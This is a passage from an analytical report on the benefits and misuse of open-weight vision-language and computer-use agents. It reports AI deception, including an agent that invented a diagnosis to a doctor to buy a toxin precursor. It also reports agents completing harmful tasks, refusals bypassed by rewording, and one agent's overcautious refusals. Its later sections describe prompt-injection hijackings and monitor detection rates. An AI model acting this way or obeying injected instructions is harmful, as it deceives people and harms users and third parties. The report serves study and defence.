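Tse and colleagues expect open weights to help people whom large developers might neglect, including speakers of languages with little written material, people in specialised professions and those without reliable internet. They offer no measurements, and Z.AI has an interest as a publisher of open models, but their expectation is plausible. A language community can fine-tune a model on its own texts without waiting for a company to decide that the language is worth supporting. It can also add missing characters to the model's vocabulary, which hosted fine-tuning usually does not allow. A clinic with a poor connection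 could run a model on a laptop to read referral letters.

Similarly, a blind person could use a vision-language model run locally to describe an unlabelled button or read out a scanned letter. A hosted model can also do this, and a larger one may make fewer mistakes, but the user would have to upload bank statements and private letters to get help with them. None of the studies above tested accessibility tools.

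A local copy also keeps working when a provider withdraws its model, a protection that hosted fine-tuning doesn't offer. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*. Digitalic reports that the interruption lasted almost three weeks. Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, but a business that had tested its work on one model would have had to test it again on another.

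### Which gains need public weights

Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning provides "most of the benefits of openness" while letting the provider monitor use and revoke access. The company sells such a service, Tinker, but also publishes open models. Its claim is much stronger for some gains than for others. The table compares hosted fine-tuning with gated downloads for approved recipients.

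| Gain | Hosted fine-tuning | Copies for approved recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on specialised documents | Mostly | Yes |
| Adaptation to a small language | Partly | Yes |
| Screenshots stay on the user's machine | No | Yes |
| Work without internet | No | Yes |
| Use continues after the provider withdraws the model | No | Yes, if the contract allows it |
| Study of the model's internal values | Very limited | Yes |
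| Any company can host the model and compete on price | No | No |
| Researchers can test it without the developer's consent | No | No |
| Anyone can share an adapted version | No | No |

Only the last three gains strictly require public weights. For most of the others, users need their own copy, but the weights don't have to be public. The wider case for openness, including help for cyber defenders and a broader spread of power, also depends largely on public weights.

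Approval would work better for large institutions, such as banks and university hospitals, that can sign a contract and prove that they protect their files. A student, a village clinic or a blind person at home probably cannot do this, and a developer has little reason to spend money on checking them. Approved copies could therefore preserve most of the privacy gain for large institutions but very little of it for individuals.

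The benefits also depend on the model's size. People who want privacy at home, offline use or accessibility need models that fit on an ordinary computer, such as the 4-billion-parameter agents. GLM-5.2 ran on eight data-centre chips in imec's test, and most people could use a model of that size only through a hosting company, which would receive their screenshots. A developer that published its small agents but offered its largest model only as a hosted service would give individuals most of the privacy they could realistically get from open weights. It would give much less to researchers who want to examine the most capable systems, or to customers who want several companies to compete to run them.

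## Misuse of models that read documents and images

People can keep their bank statements private by using a model that runs on their own computer, but a thief can use one to read someone else's statements with the same privacy. Until recently, finding something specific in a large collection of scans, photographs or messages usually meant paying people to look. Keyword searches work on typed text, but they miss a photographed contract or a hint in a conversation. A vision-language model can read all of these at low cost. The open document reader olmOCR, for example, converts a million pages to text for about $200.

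Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple formula to explain why this matters to criminals:

$$\text{value of an attack} = (\text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims}) - \text{cost of developing it}.$$

Criminals who attack many people at once have had to treat them all alike, typically by encrypting their files and charging a fee to restore them. Studying each victim would bring in more money from each, but the labour would cost too much. If a model does this work, criminals can tailor an attack to each of many victims. Errors also matter less than in most uses of AI, because a criminal whose model fails on one victim in ten loses only about a tenth of the income.

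### Sorting stolen files

Extortion gangs have the most obvious use for models that can read documents in bulk. Many now threaten to publish a company's files instead of encrypting them. Demands to suppress stolen data rose from 49% of extortion claims at Resilience, a cyber insurance firm, in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second (Claims Journal, 2026). A gang with a terabyte of stolen files has to work out which ones the victim would pay most to keep secret, and a model can read the files for it.

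Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. An older tool, which companies use to find sensitive data in their own files, found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. It also found information that pattern searches would struggle to find, such as an executive's affair with another employee.

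The older tool cost $1.50 for the whole collection, and the cheapest language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. A person who spent 30 seconds on each email would need more than 4,000 hours. Both models are closed, and the material was typed text. The best open models of 2026 are much stronger than either, so the result for text probably applies to them too. Scans would add reading errors, especially in small print.

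In an early criminal case involving an open model, a ransomware hacker told a security firm that he had used Meta's Llama to sift through stolen data, though not to carry out the hack (Transformer, *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, 2024). His own statement is the only evidence for this.

The later cases are better documented, but they involve closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had banned an extortionist who was using Claude Code, its programming agent. According to SecurityWeek, the extortionist stole records that included social security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents subject to US arms export rules. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* reports that the extortionist also had Claude assess which data to take and how much money to demand.

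A group called FulcrumSec routinely does such analysis. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes the group's attack on the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, from which it claims to have taken 700,717 files. The group says that a team of AI agents analysed some of the material, and that the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of work. It demanded $25 million. FulcrumSec has a reason to exaggerate, but the cost of reading the files was probably not an obstacle. If they averaged ten pages each, olmOCR could convert them all to text for about $1,400.

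A model can also search files in languages the thief does not know. SentinelLABS gives the example of a Russian speaker who might overlook a file called "Rechnung", German for "invoice". But someone still has to break in and get the victim to pay. FulcrumSec typically enters through exposed passwords, unpatched software or badly configured storage, and does not need AI for that. Uren reports that victims of data extortion are paying less often, and that two people who used AI to hack many organisations had trouble making money from it. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware & Cyber Threat Insights Report* (2026) describes AI as a productivity tool for analysing stolen data and personalising negotiations.

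Criminals can do all of this without open weights by stealing access to closed models. FulcrumSec, which breached the technology company Avnet in October 2025, said it had used Avnet's own OpenAI key to pay for ChatGPT's summary of the company's data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. But the owner can cancel a stolen key, and the provider may notice the requests. A downloaded model carries neither risk, and SentinelLABS expects the most capable gangs to move to models they host themselves.

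It is hard to tell how far this has already happened. SentinelLABS points out that most of what outsiders know comes from AI companies' reports on their own services, which would rarely reveal the use of a downloaded model. Most known cases involve closed models, but this is therefore weak evidence that criminals prefer them.

### Surveillance through photographs and video

State agencies and their contractors are the main users in the documented surveillance cases. They often hold more footage, photographs and messages than their staff can examine. A model can replace some of the analysts who watch, read and write reports. It can search footage by description, for example for a person carrying a red bag out of a certain building, and summarise what someone did over several weeks. It does not replace face recognition software, because identifying a stranger by face requires a database of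 known faces.

If a camera supplies one frame per second and each frame takes 256 visual tokens, as in Gemma 3, the model would process 86,400 frames and about 22 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost the agency roughly $2.20 a day per camera, or 22 cents at one frame every ten seconds. With so few tokens per image, a model could probably follow a red bag but would miss a distant number plate.

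The evidence on accuracy is indirect. In the phone study by Cen and colleagues, models picked out most of the private details in screenshots, but the study did not include photographs or video of people in public places. But spies can obtain screenshots too. Anthropic describes an Iranian actor who used Claude to build spyware that captured keystrokes in Telegram as well as screenshots.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tests whether models can recognise that several online accounts belong to one person. The 200 tasks used artificial social media posts set around protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 did about as well as the best closed models on easy and medium tasks. It fell behind on hard ones, which had more irrelevant material and fictional people who hid their identities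 more carefully. Anthropic estimates that a person would need 2.5 hours just to read a median task of 37,000 words, while Claude Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes. No human analysts attempted the tasks, so the results don't show whether the models are as accurate as people.

The clearest documented case with video took place in China. According to Anthropic, a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military loaded material about one person into what they thought was Kimi, and wanted to know whether the person was behaving abnormally. The material came from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Anthropic says it saw the request because Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. If the user had downloaded an open-weight Kimi model and run it privately, neither company would have known. It is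 unclear whether the model interpreted the video itself or only records derived from it.

A consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform collects calls and text messages, and a language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept working because it runs on local models. It processes communications, not pictures, but an agency could run a vision-language model on camera footage in the same way.

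Refusals offer only a little protection in hosted models. Claude refused a Chinese user's request for a report on potential unrest, but when the user reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". People can remove refusals from open models altogether.

A private stalker is limited mainly by access to footage, since few individuals can tap a city's cameras. Agencies that already have the footage are limited mostly by the model's errors. An extortionist loses income when a model makes a mistake, but when a security service's model wrongly marks someone as suspicious, that person suffers the consequences. The service may therefore be willing to use a fairly inaccurate model.

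### Locating where a photograph was taken

Phones often store coordinates in a photograph's file, but many social media sites remove them. Without them, finding where a picture was taken means working from road markings, plants, shop signs and architecture. Skilled investigators can do this, but it takes time. A model does it in a single request, which helps journalists checking a picture and also stalkers looking for a person.

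Anthropic tested how well models could identify where a photograph was taken, using 6,000 Flickr photographs from every continent. The models had to answer from the picture alone, without search tools or stored coordinates. For a human comparison, Anthropic used published results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene.

| Model or players | Weights | Median error (km) | Within 1 km (%) |
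|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 37 | 23.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 47 | 23.1 |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division | – | 151 | – |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | – | 174 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 181 | 18.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 384 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 385 | 16.7 |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | – | 1,714 | – |

The comparison with people is loose because the players and the models saw different scenes. The players could turn and move around, which gave them more clues, but Flickr pictures are more varied. The comparison between models is more reliable. A separate run on photographs newer than the models' training data gave similar results, so the results were probably not just due to memorization.

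Kimi K3's two scores look inconsistent at first. Its median error is as large as Sonnet 5's, but it places one photograph in six within a kilometre, almost as many as Opus 5. It seems to recognise some places precisely and to guess badly elsewhere. A stalker would care more about the precise answers, and would usually have more than one picture. If each of five pictures had an independent 16.7% chance, the chance of at least one answer within a kilometre would be

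$$1 - (1 - 0.167)^5 \approx 0.60.$$

Pictures by the same person tend to show similar places, so the real figure is probably lower. The stalker would also have to work out which answer was right. Famous names can mislead models, for instance. One test picture showed a pub in Cape Town, which Mythos 5 identified correctly. A better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Opus eventually chose Melbourne.

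People also reveal in their writing where they live. In another of Anthropic's tests, models with a search tool tried to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts. Kimi K3's median error was 26 km, compared with 20 km for the best Claude model. At least one of the six models reliably placed 8% of the users within a kilometre of home, mostly because those users had mentioned a street, a venue or a campus building. Someone who combined posts with photographs could presumably do better than with either alone.

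The photograph test leaves out some of the difficulties of real cases. Anthropic removed pictures that nobody could locate, such as close-ups, and an old holiday picture is little help in finding where a person is now. But a real user could check the model's guesses against maps and street images, which the test did not allow. The closest documented case is a China-based operation that used Claude to locate Uyghur businesses and individuals in Syria. It worked mainly from chat-group messages, so it is evidence of demand for this kind of work but not of success with photographs.

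### Fraud with identity and financial documents

Some fraudsters use a real person's details, and others present a forged or altered document. A vision-language model mainly helps with the first approach. It can extract names, numbers and dates from thousands of stolen passport scans, cheques and bank statements into a table, which someone would otherwise have to do by hand. It outputs text, so it cannot draw a convincing passport.

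The cheque study by Patel and colleagues, in which a small fine-tuned open model beat GPT-5, is a reasonable measure of this reading step, because a thief with a pile of stolen cheques needs the same skill as the insurer that ran the study. But stolen collections tend to mix layouts, and fine-tuning helped much less on an unfamiliar layout, so the thief's accuracy would probably be lower. The study also doesn't show whether a bank would accept the stolen details.

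A model's ability to read images often adds little for criminals, because much of what they steal is already text. Anthropic (2025) lists a case in which a criminal used AI to analyse records from password-stealing malware and profile the victims, and another involving services that supply synthetic identities. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacker who used AI while developing a shop for stolen payment cards. The shop's software also made several stolen French databases searchable, including one with about 400,000 telecom customers and their bank account numbers.

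Passing an identity check is the harder part for a fraudster. Another group in the report avoided forgery by luring people to a fake verification site. The victims completed a genuine check there, and the group captured their documents and the approved session. Checks that require a live person on video remain an obstacle, though criminals can pay someone to appear. One Chinese company ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps with over 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. It hired real people for the video calls because the AI personas could not make them.

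### Reading images and generating them

The dating company used a small model from another developer to rate the attractiveness of faces and screen photographs, and a separate image-editing model to make the personas' pictures. Claude wrote most of the messages. Anthropic does not name the other models or say whether their weights were public.

Open image generators have a worse record than open models that read images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery online, reported in 2023 that offenders were making such material with generators downloaded to their own computers, in some cases after fine-tuning them on pictures of real victims. Because offenders could work offline, no company could see or stop them. Bengio and colleagues note that there is still little systematic data on how common AI-generated intimate imagery and similar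 abuses are. Vision-language models are just as hard to control, since people can also run them offline, fine-tune them and copy them. The risk of harm is only partly comparable. A generator's output can itself be illegal and harmful, so one person with one computer can complete the crime. A model that reads images produces text, and a criminal who wants to profit from it still needs stolen files, footage or a victim who will pay. Misuse of models that read is also harder to detect, because investigators can find generated images as they circulate, while a summary of stolen files may never leave the thief's computer. A short list of known cases is therefore less reassuring for models that read than for generators.

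## Misuse of models that operate computers

A chatbot can write a fraudulent advertisement, but someone still has to post it. Posting it under 500 concert announcements means finding each announcement, opening the comment box, pasting the text and sending it. A computer-use agent can do all of this from one instruction. The person may learn nothing new, but they save hours of work.

Criminals already automate such work with scripts, programs that follow fixed steps. Someone has to write a script for each site and repair it when the pages change. An agent that reads the screen can make both tasks unnecessary, even on a site with no interface for programs. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, give the example of the Chinese video service Douyin, which supports direct messages in its phone app but not on its website. An agent that controls a phone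 can send them. Scripts are usually faster and cheaper where they work, so agents probably help most with sites that are unfamiliar or change often.

### CUAHarm and the models of 2025

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents complete harmful tasks as well as whether they refuse them. Their benchmark, CUAHarm, has 104 tasks. They call the tasks expert-written, although language models drafted some and people revised the drafts. Half the tasks require the agent to do something harmful on a computer, such as turning off a firewall, altering a company's revenue figures or deleting logs. The other half are requests common in chatbot tests, such as writing fake news.

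Each agent had one attempt at each task, normally with up to 15 steps, on an isolated machine that the team reset every time. The instructions were plain requests, without tricks to get around refusals. A fixed program then checked the machine's state, for example whether the firewall was off. An agent that agreed to a task but failed at it therefore scored nothing.

The table gives percentages for the 52 computer tasks. The agents did them once by typing commands into a terminal (a text window for controlling a computer) and once by looking at screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

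| Model | Weights | Terminal: completed | Terminal: refused | Screen: completed | Screen: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 90.4 | 1.9 | 88.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 84.6 | 0.0 | 40.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Open | 80.8 | 1.9 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 65.4 | 9.6 | 17.3 | 23.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 59.6 | 30.8 | 53.8 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 57.7 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
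| Claude 4 Sonnet | Closed | 53.8 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 51.9 | 36.5 | 17.3 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 42.3 | 55.8 | 21.2 | 59.6 |

On average, the models completed 65% of the tasks in the terminal and 28% on the screen, where they often opened unrelated programs and got stuck. The two open models were built for text, so their screen scores are weak evidence about open vision-language models. UI-TARS-1.5, an agent that ByteDance trained to use screens, completed 42% of the screen tasks and refused 4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost as well on the screen as in the terminal, which suggests that models' difficulty with screens was temporary.

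Tian and colleagues conclude that newer models are riskier, but their figures are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed three more terminal tasks than its predecessor, while GPT-5 completed eight fewer than GPT-4o.

Their test of refusals is more informative. When they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet harmless versions of the same tasks, it refused none and its success rate rose from 59.6% to 82.7%. Refusals had therefore lowered its success rate on the harmful tasks by about 23 percentage points. Anyone who trained the refusals out of a similar open model could expect to recover most of that difference.

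Refusals were also weaker when a model acted as an agent. Claude 4 Sonnet fulfilled 4% of the 52 common harmful requests as a chatbot and 21% as an agent, and Llama 3.3 rose from 10% to 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, falling from 29% to 17%.

### Open agents in the tests of 2026

Sun and colleagues ran agents on a physical phone with commercial apps. The 50 tasks came from real violations of Chinese laws and regulations, including harassment, fraud, fake reviews and illegal purchases. A reviewer had to approve each action and blocked the final harmful one, such as the tap that would have sent an abusive comment. People then judged whether the agent had completed the task.

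| Model | Weights | Completed (%) | Refused (%) | Seconds per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM-Phone | Open | 96 | 0 | 89 | Run locally |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 86 | 14 | 320 | $0.215 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Open | 78 | 0 | 58 | Run locally |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | Closed | 78 | 20 | 272 | $0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 6 | 76 | 204 | $0.121 |

The two open agents never refused. GUI-Owl fits on a single consumer graphics card and was faster than a person, who took 78 seconds on average. It had earlier scored only 5.7% on an unfamiliar desktop test, so it probably succeeded here because the tasks were short and the kinds of app were familiar.

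When Sun and colleagues asked GUI-Owl, a model trained to operate computers, to judge 144 harmful tasks, it recognised 69% of them as harmful. But it refused none of the same tasks when given them as instructions. The researchers suspect that training it to use screens weakened its earlier safety training, or that refusals learned in conversation carry over poorly to actions.

The study has two weaknesses as a measure of harm. Some of its violations, such as posts that discourage marriage, would be lawful opinion in many countries. For bulk tasks, such as posting many comments, the study counted two actions as success, so it doesn't show that an agent could run a long campaign.

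*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used 2,653 tasks that split a harmful aim into steps that each look legitimate. Most involve code and commands rather than a screen. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-4.6 took the harmful action in 82.9% of all tasks when it ran in Claude Code. The harness made a large difference for some models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, had a rate of 24.6% in Claude Code and 71.1% in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. People who host a model themselves can choose the more permissive harness. These rates rely on a language model's judgment of what was harmful, which is weaker evidence than CUAHarm's inspection of the machine.

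### Opening accounts in bulk

Fraudsters, spammers and propagandists all need accounts that appear to belong to different people. An agent can fill in the sign-up forms and answer the confirmation emails in place of a person. This was already feasible in January 2025. In tests for OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the agent registered with a cloud provider and started a rented machine in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed instructions.

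Criminals can also open and manage many accounts without an agent that reads the screen. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal whose bots opened accounts at exchanges and marketplaces and stored the verified ones for later use. The criminal used Claude in the wider operation, but Anthropic does not say that a model operated the sign-up pages, and ordinary scripts may have done so. Check Point Research reported in October 2026 that browsers that disguise a user's identity let one operator manage many accounts.

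Sites can still limit sign-ups from one device, require a phone number and check identity documents. In Агентство «Москва»'s *ИИ-агенты могут регистрировать аккаунты на людей без их согласия*, the Russian lawyer Ruslan Rashitkhanov distinguishes filling in a form from proving that a live person is in front of the camera. He says there is too little public data to conclude that criminals are getting past Russian services' biometric checks in large numbers without human help. Even one failure can seriously harm the person whose details a criminal uses. The article describes an American woman who was arrested after someone opened a payment account in her name and cheated a buyer of $1,000. Nothing in the article suggests that the fraudster used AI.

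An operation can run many accounts and still fail to attract an audience. *AI scaling fake newsrooms, surveillance, and online dating scams* (Shivam, 2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to help run about 70 fake news sites. The network had roughly 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 others that posted comments. It published at least 8,913 articles, most of which attracted little genuine engagement.

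### Fraud and harassment through ordinary websites

Here the agent replaces the person who finds targets, sends messages and posts comments. In a larger version of the phone test, which compared agents' actions with recorded examples, fraud was the easiest category for almost every model. GUI-Owl completed 68% of the fraud tasks. Many of these tasks consisted of ordinary steps such as sending a message, while fake reviews and mass reporting required going through more menus. The test did not measure whether anyone would believe the messages.

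At 58 seconds per task, one copy of GUI-Owl could attempt about 1,500 tasks a day and complete nearly 1,200 if its 78% success rate held. Sending that many messages under a limit of 20 a day per account would require about 58 accounts. Rate limits therefore work best on sites that also make it hard to get new accounts. They do much less to prevent harassment of a single person, for whom 20 messages a day may already be too many.

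Payment checks help when a criminal uses a stolen card or account, but they do little when criminals spend their own money. In one of Sun and colleagues' trials, the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 bought a prescription-only product that can serve as an ingredient for a highly toxic substance. It invented a diagnosis, obtained a prescription from an online doctor and paid from an account that required no password for payments. The doctor's approval was the check that mattered, because a password would only have made the agent wait for its user, who wanted the purchase. A person could have told the doctor the same lie, but the agent could repeat the attempt with little effort, so sellers need checks that don't rely on what the buyer tells them.

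### Checks meant to tell people from machines

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that many sites show to suspected bots, originally used distorted text that people could read and software could not. Vision-language models have made this test less reliable. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) notes that newer CAPTCHAs also check for signs of human behaviour and set tasks with several steps. The fraudster in Anthropic's account-opening case paid a commercial service to solve the puzzles. An open agent that could solve them would mainly reduce such criminals' costs.

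Phone apps have fewer signals for detecting agents than websites do. Sun and colleagues explain that an agent on a phone sends ordinary touches to an app and does not expose the technical traces that websites use to detect automated browsers.

Even if a site could detect every automated visitor, its operator would still have to decide which ones to admit, because many now act for honest customers. The lack of a verified identity is poor evidence of bad intent, since 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 had none, according to Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*).

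Attackers can also pose as AI agents. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes a conventional attack with stolen passwords, in which traffic using a popular agent's name made 414,210 visits to a marketplace's sign-in page in one week. The figures come from Cequence, another seller of protection. It advises sites to reserve extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account. In Cequence's sample of genuine agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, so most would not trigger these checks.

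### Stages of a computer intrusion

An agent can replace some of the skilled people an intrusion needs to search for a way in, move through the network and collect data. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored operation that the company detected in September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 targets, according to Fortune (2025).

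The 2026 cases were faster and involved more kinds of attacker. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data from roughly 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours they also copied sign-in tokens for more than 40 organisations, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In another breach, one stolen developer token led to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

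Agents did most of this through commands and code. This is consistent with CUAHarm, where nearly every model was more effective in a terminal than in a graphical interface. Vision would help with systems that have only a visual interface, but attackers can often use ordinary automation there too. For example, a Russian espionage group used automated browsers and an open-source library to link victims' WhatsApp accounts to its own devices.

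Open models can probably now support a campaign like the one in September 2025. In AISI's simulated network attacks, the open model GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it detected the campaign. Anthropic also notes that anyone can download attack frameworks that reproduce much of the software around the model.

The defences are largely the usual ones: prompt software updates, a second factor at sign-in, narrow permissions and quick cancellation of stolen credentials. Tools that recognise known malware may become less useful. The Russian group's agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until none of them did. Narrow permissions still help because they limit what undetected malware can reach. Defenders can use the same models, but whether they gain more than attackers is disputed.

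### What a provider sees and what a website sees

The provider of a hosted agent receives the user's instruction, which is often the clearest sign of intent. OpenAI reported that Operator refused 97% of tasks in the company's own test of illicit activities, and said it would use automated and human review to find abuse after launch. This caution also extended to harmless requests, where Operator avoided unnecessary refusals only 55% of the time in a standard test, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

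A provider can also compare activity across its customers. Suppose a fraudster uses agents to run 1,000 accounts, 20 on each of 50 websites. A provider that hosts the agents could notice 1,000 similar jobs and close every customer account behind them. If the fraudster hosts the agents instead, each website can see and close only its own 20 accounts.

Providers' monitoring is imperfect but improves with repetition. Tian and colleagues had other language models watch the agents in CUAHarm, and these monitors caught an average of 77% of the harmful computer tasks. If the chances were independent, an account that attempted five such tasks would trigger at least one alarm with a probability of

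$$1 - (1 - 0.77)^5 \approx 0.999.$$

The real figure is probably lower, because a monitor that misses one task is likely to miss similar ones. The test also does not measure false alarms on harmless tasks, which limit how readily a provider can act.

Criminals can use stolen API keys to make their requests appear to come from the keys' owners, which makes it harder for the provider to identify them. Anthropic describes resellers who switch to new keys as the old ones run out. Still, the provider keeps a record that investigators can examine later.

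Websites have to infer intent from behaviour. At one consumer brand, Cequence blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic looked human enough to evade conventional bot detection. At a telecoms company, traffic that resembled ordinary desktop browsers was signing in and reviewing bills. Almost all of it switched to a new browser version within about 48 hours, while human customers took two weeks, which suggested that one operator managed all the browsers. Help Net Security traces that traffic to a newly launched consumer agent. A small set of self-hosted agents would be much less conspicuous, although someone who ran thousands on identical software might reveal them by updating them all at once.

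Websites also have information that a provider lacks, such as failed payments and complaints from victims, but they usually receive it after the harm has begun.

### Documented misuse and the missing open models

Almost all the documented cases involve closed models. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* reports 13,873 recorded actions, or about 17 per account. Check Point Research reports that a Russian-speaking criminal used commercial AI tools to abuse credentials on 600 network security devices in 55 countries in early 2026, but does not name the models.

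None of these cases clearly shows a downloaded model operating a screen to commit a crime. One explanation is that such misuse is rare, because closed models are stronger on long tasks, stolen access to them can cost a criminal nothing, and scripts already handle much bulk work. In the cases Anthropic could observe, agents mostly used code and commands, which suggests that criminals had limited use for screen operation. However, Anthropic selects notable cases rather than typical ones.

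The other explanation is that misuse goes unseen. As with stolen files, providers' reports would rarely reveal the use of a downloaded model. A website may detect automation without identifying the model that runs it.

Rarity is the more convincing explanation for complex intrusions, where using a stronger model is worth the risk of detection, but it is less convincing for short, repetitive fraud and harassment. In the phone tests, small open agents already did well on such tasks without refusing, and a victim could not tell what had sent the messages.

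## Attacks on the people who run these models

An agent can also harm the person who runs it. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a page, document or picture, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Vision-language models are prone to this because the user's request and the screenshot reach the model in a single sequence of tokens, with nothing that reliably marks whose instructions it should follow. *SnapGuard* (2026), which presents a detector for such attacks, attributes this vulnerability to agents' inability to tell ordinary page content from malicious content.

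A hijacked agent acts with its user's permissions. In August 2026 the cybersecurity firm Zenity demonstrated this on Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. The researchers asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter, and hidden instructions on the newsletter's page sent it to the user's open WhatsApp session, where it messaged every contact, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. WhatsApp itself had no flaw. Browsers normally stop one website from interfering with another, but that protection does little when an agent moves between sites. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that Zenity also used a calendar invitation to take over a whole PC through Perplexity's Comet browser in about five seconds. Both demonstrations show that such attacks are possible in closed products, but neither measures how often they happen.

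In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how often such tricks work on Qwen3-VL, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. They put pop-ups on imitations of ten websites, including Amazon and the BBC. A typical pop-up asked the visitor to sign in again, but its button led to a site the attacker controlled, and the screenshot did not show the address. In 92% of 540 runs, the agent typed into the fake sign-in form, granted a permission or requested the attacker's file. Many people would probably click on these pop-ups too, but the study did not test this.

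Documents can also carry instructions. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), injections succeeded 84 to 90% of the time on three small open models, 56% on GPT-4o and 11% on Claude Sonnet 5. The open models date from 2024 or earlier, so their age and size may explain much of the difference. But *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports success rates above 82% for instructions in images on three newer open models, including Qwen3.6-27B.

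### What changes when attackers have the weights

An attacker with a model's weights can test attacks on an exact copy as often as they like without a provider noticing. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) studies an attacker who uses the model's parameters to prepare an image before any agent sees it. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested five open or publicly available models with prepared patterns in part of a picture, and found that the patterns could lead to real actions on the computer.

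Simple deception doesn't require the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how a defence worked but had no access to the weights of either the defence or the agent. With up to ten tries per page, this attacker hijacked the screenshot agent in 91.87% of runs on average across ten defences. A selection of the resulting pages also worked on two other open models, Gemma 4 (92.2% of runs) and Muse Glimmer (83.9%).

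Many people run identical copies of a popular open model, so a page that hijacks one copy will probably hijack others. Customers of a closed model also share its weaknesses, but the provider can fix these for everyone at once, while a fix to an open model reaches only people who update. Perplexity, for example, fixed the Comet flaw before Zenity announced it, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026). Derivatives of an open model probably inherit some of the original's weaknesses, and their developers have to fix these themselves.

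This advantage of closed models depends on providers using it. According to SC Media, Google was the only one of five browser makers to fix every flaw Zenity reported. The Comet flaw was in the browser software, not the model's weights, so the maintainers of an open harness could fix a similar flaw without retraining the model. Users would have to install the update, though.

Defenders can also study the released weights. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes a defence that suppresses injected instructions by changing a model's internal values, which outsiders cannot change in a closed model. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports that retraining the image encoder improves resistance, even to hostile images prepared on a different model.

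Detectors are harder to get right. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one on their attack pages, and it stopped every hijacking. But it also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the agent that received only screenshots, and 76.7% for an agent that also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. If one pop-up in 1,000 were malicious, the lower rate would still mean about 389 false alarms for each real attack. The team tested this detector only on the original pop-ups, not on new ones designed to evade it. For now, the weights probably help attackers more than defenders, because an attacker needs only one page that works, while a useful detector must also avoid flagging thousands of harmless pages.

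### Attacks that carry over to closed models

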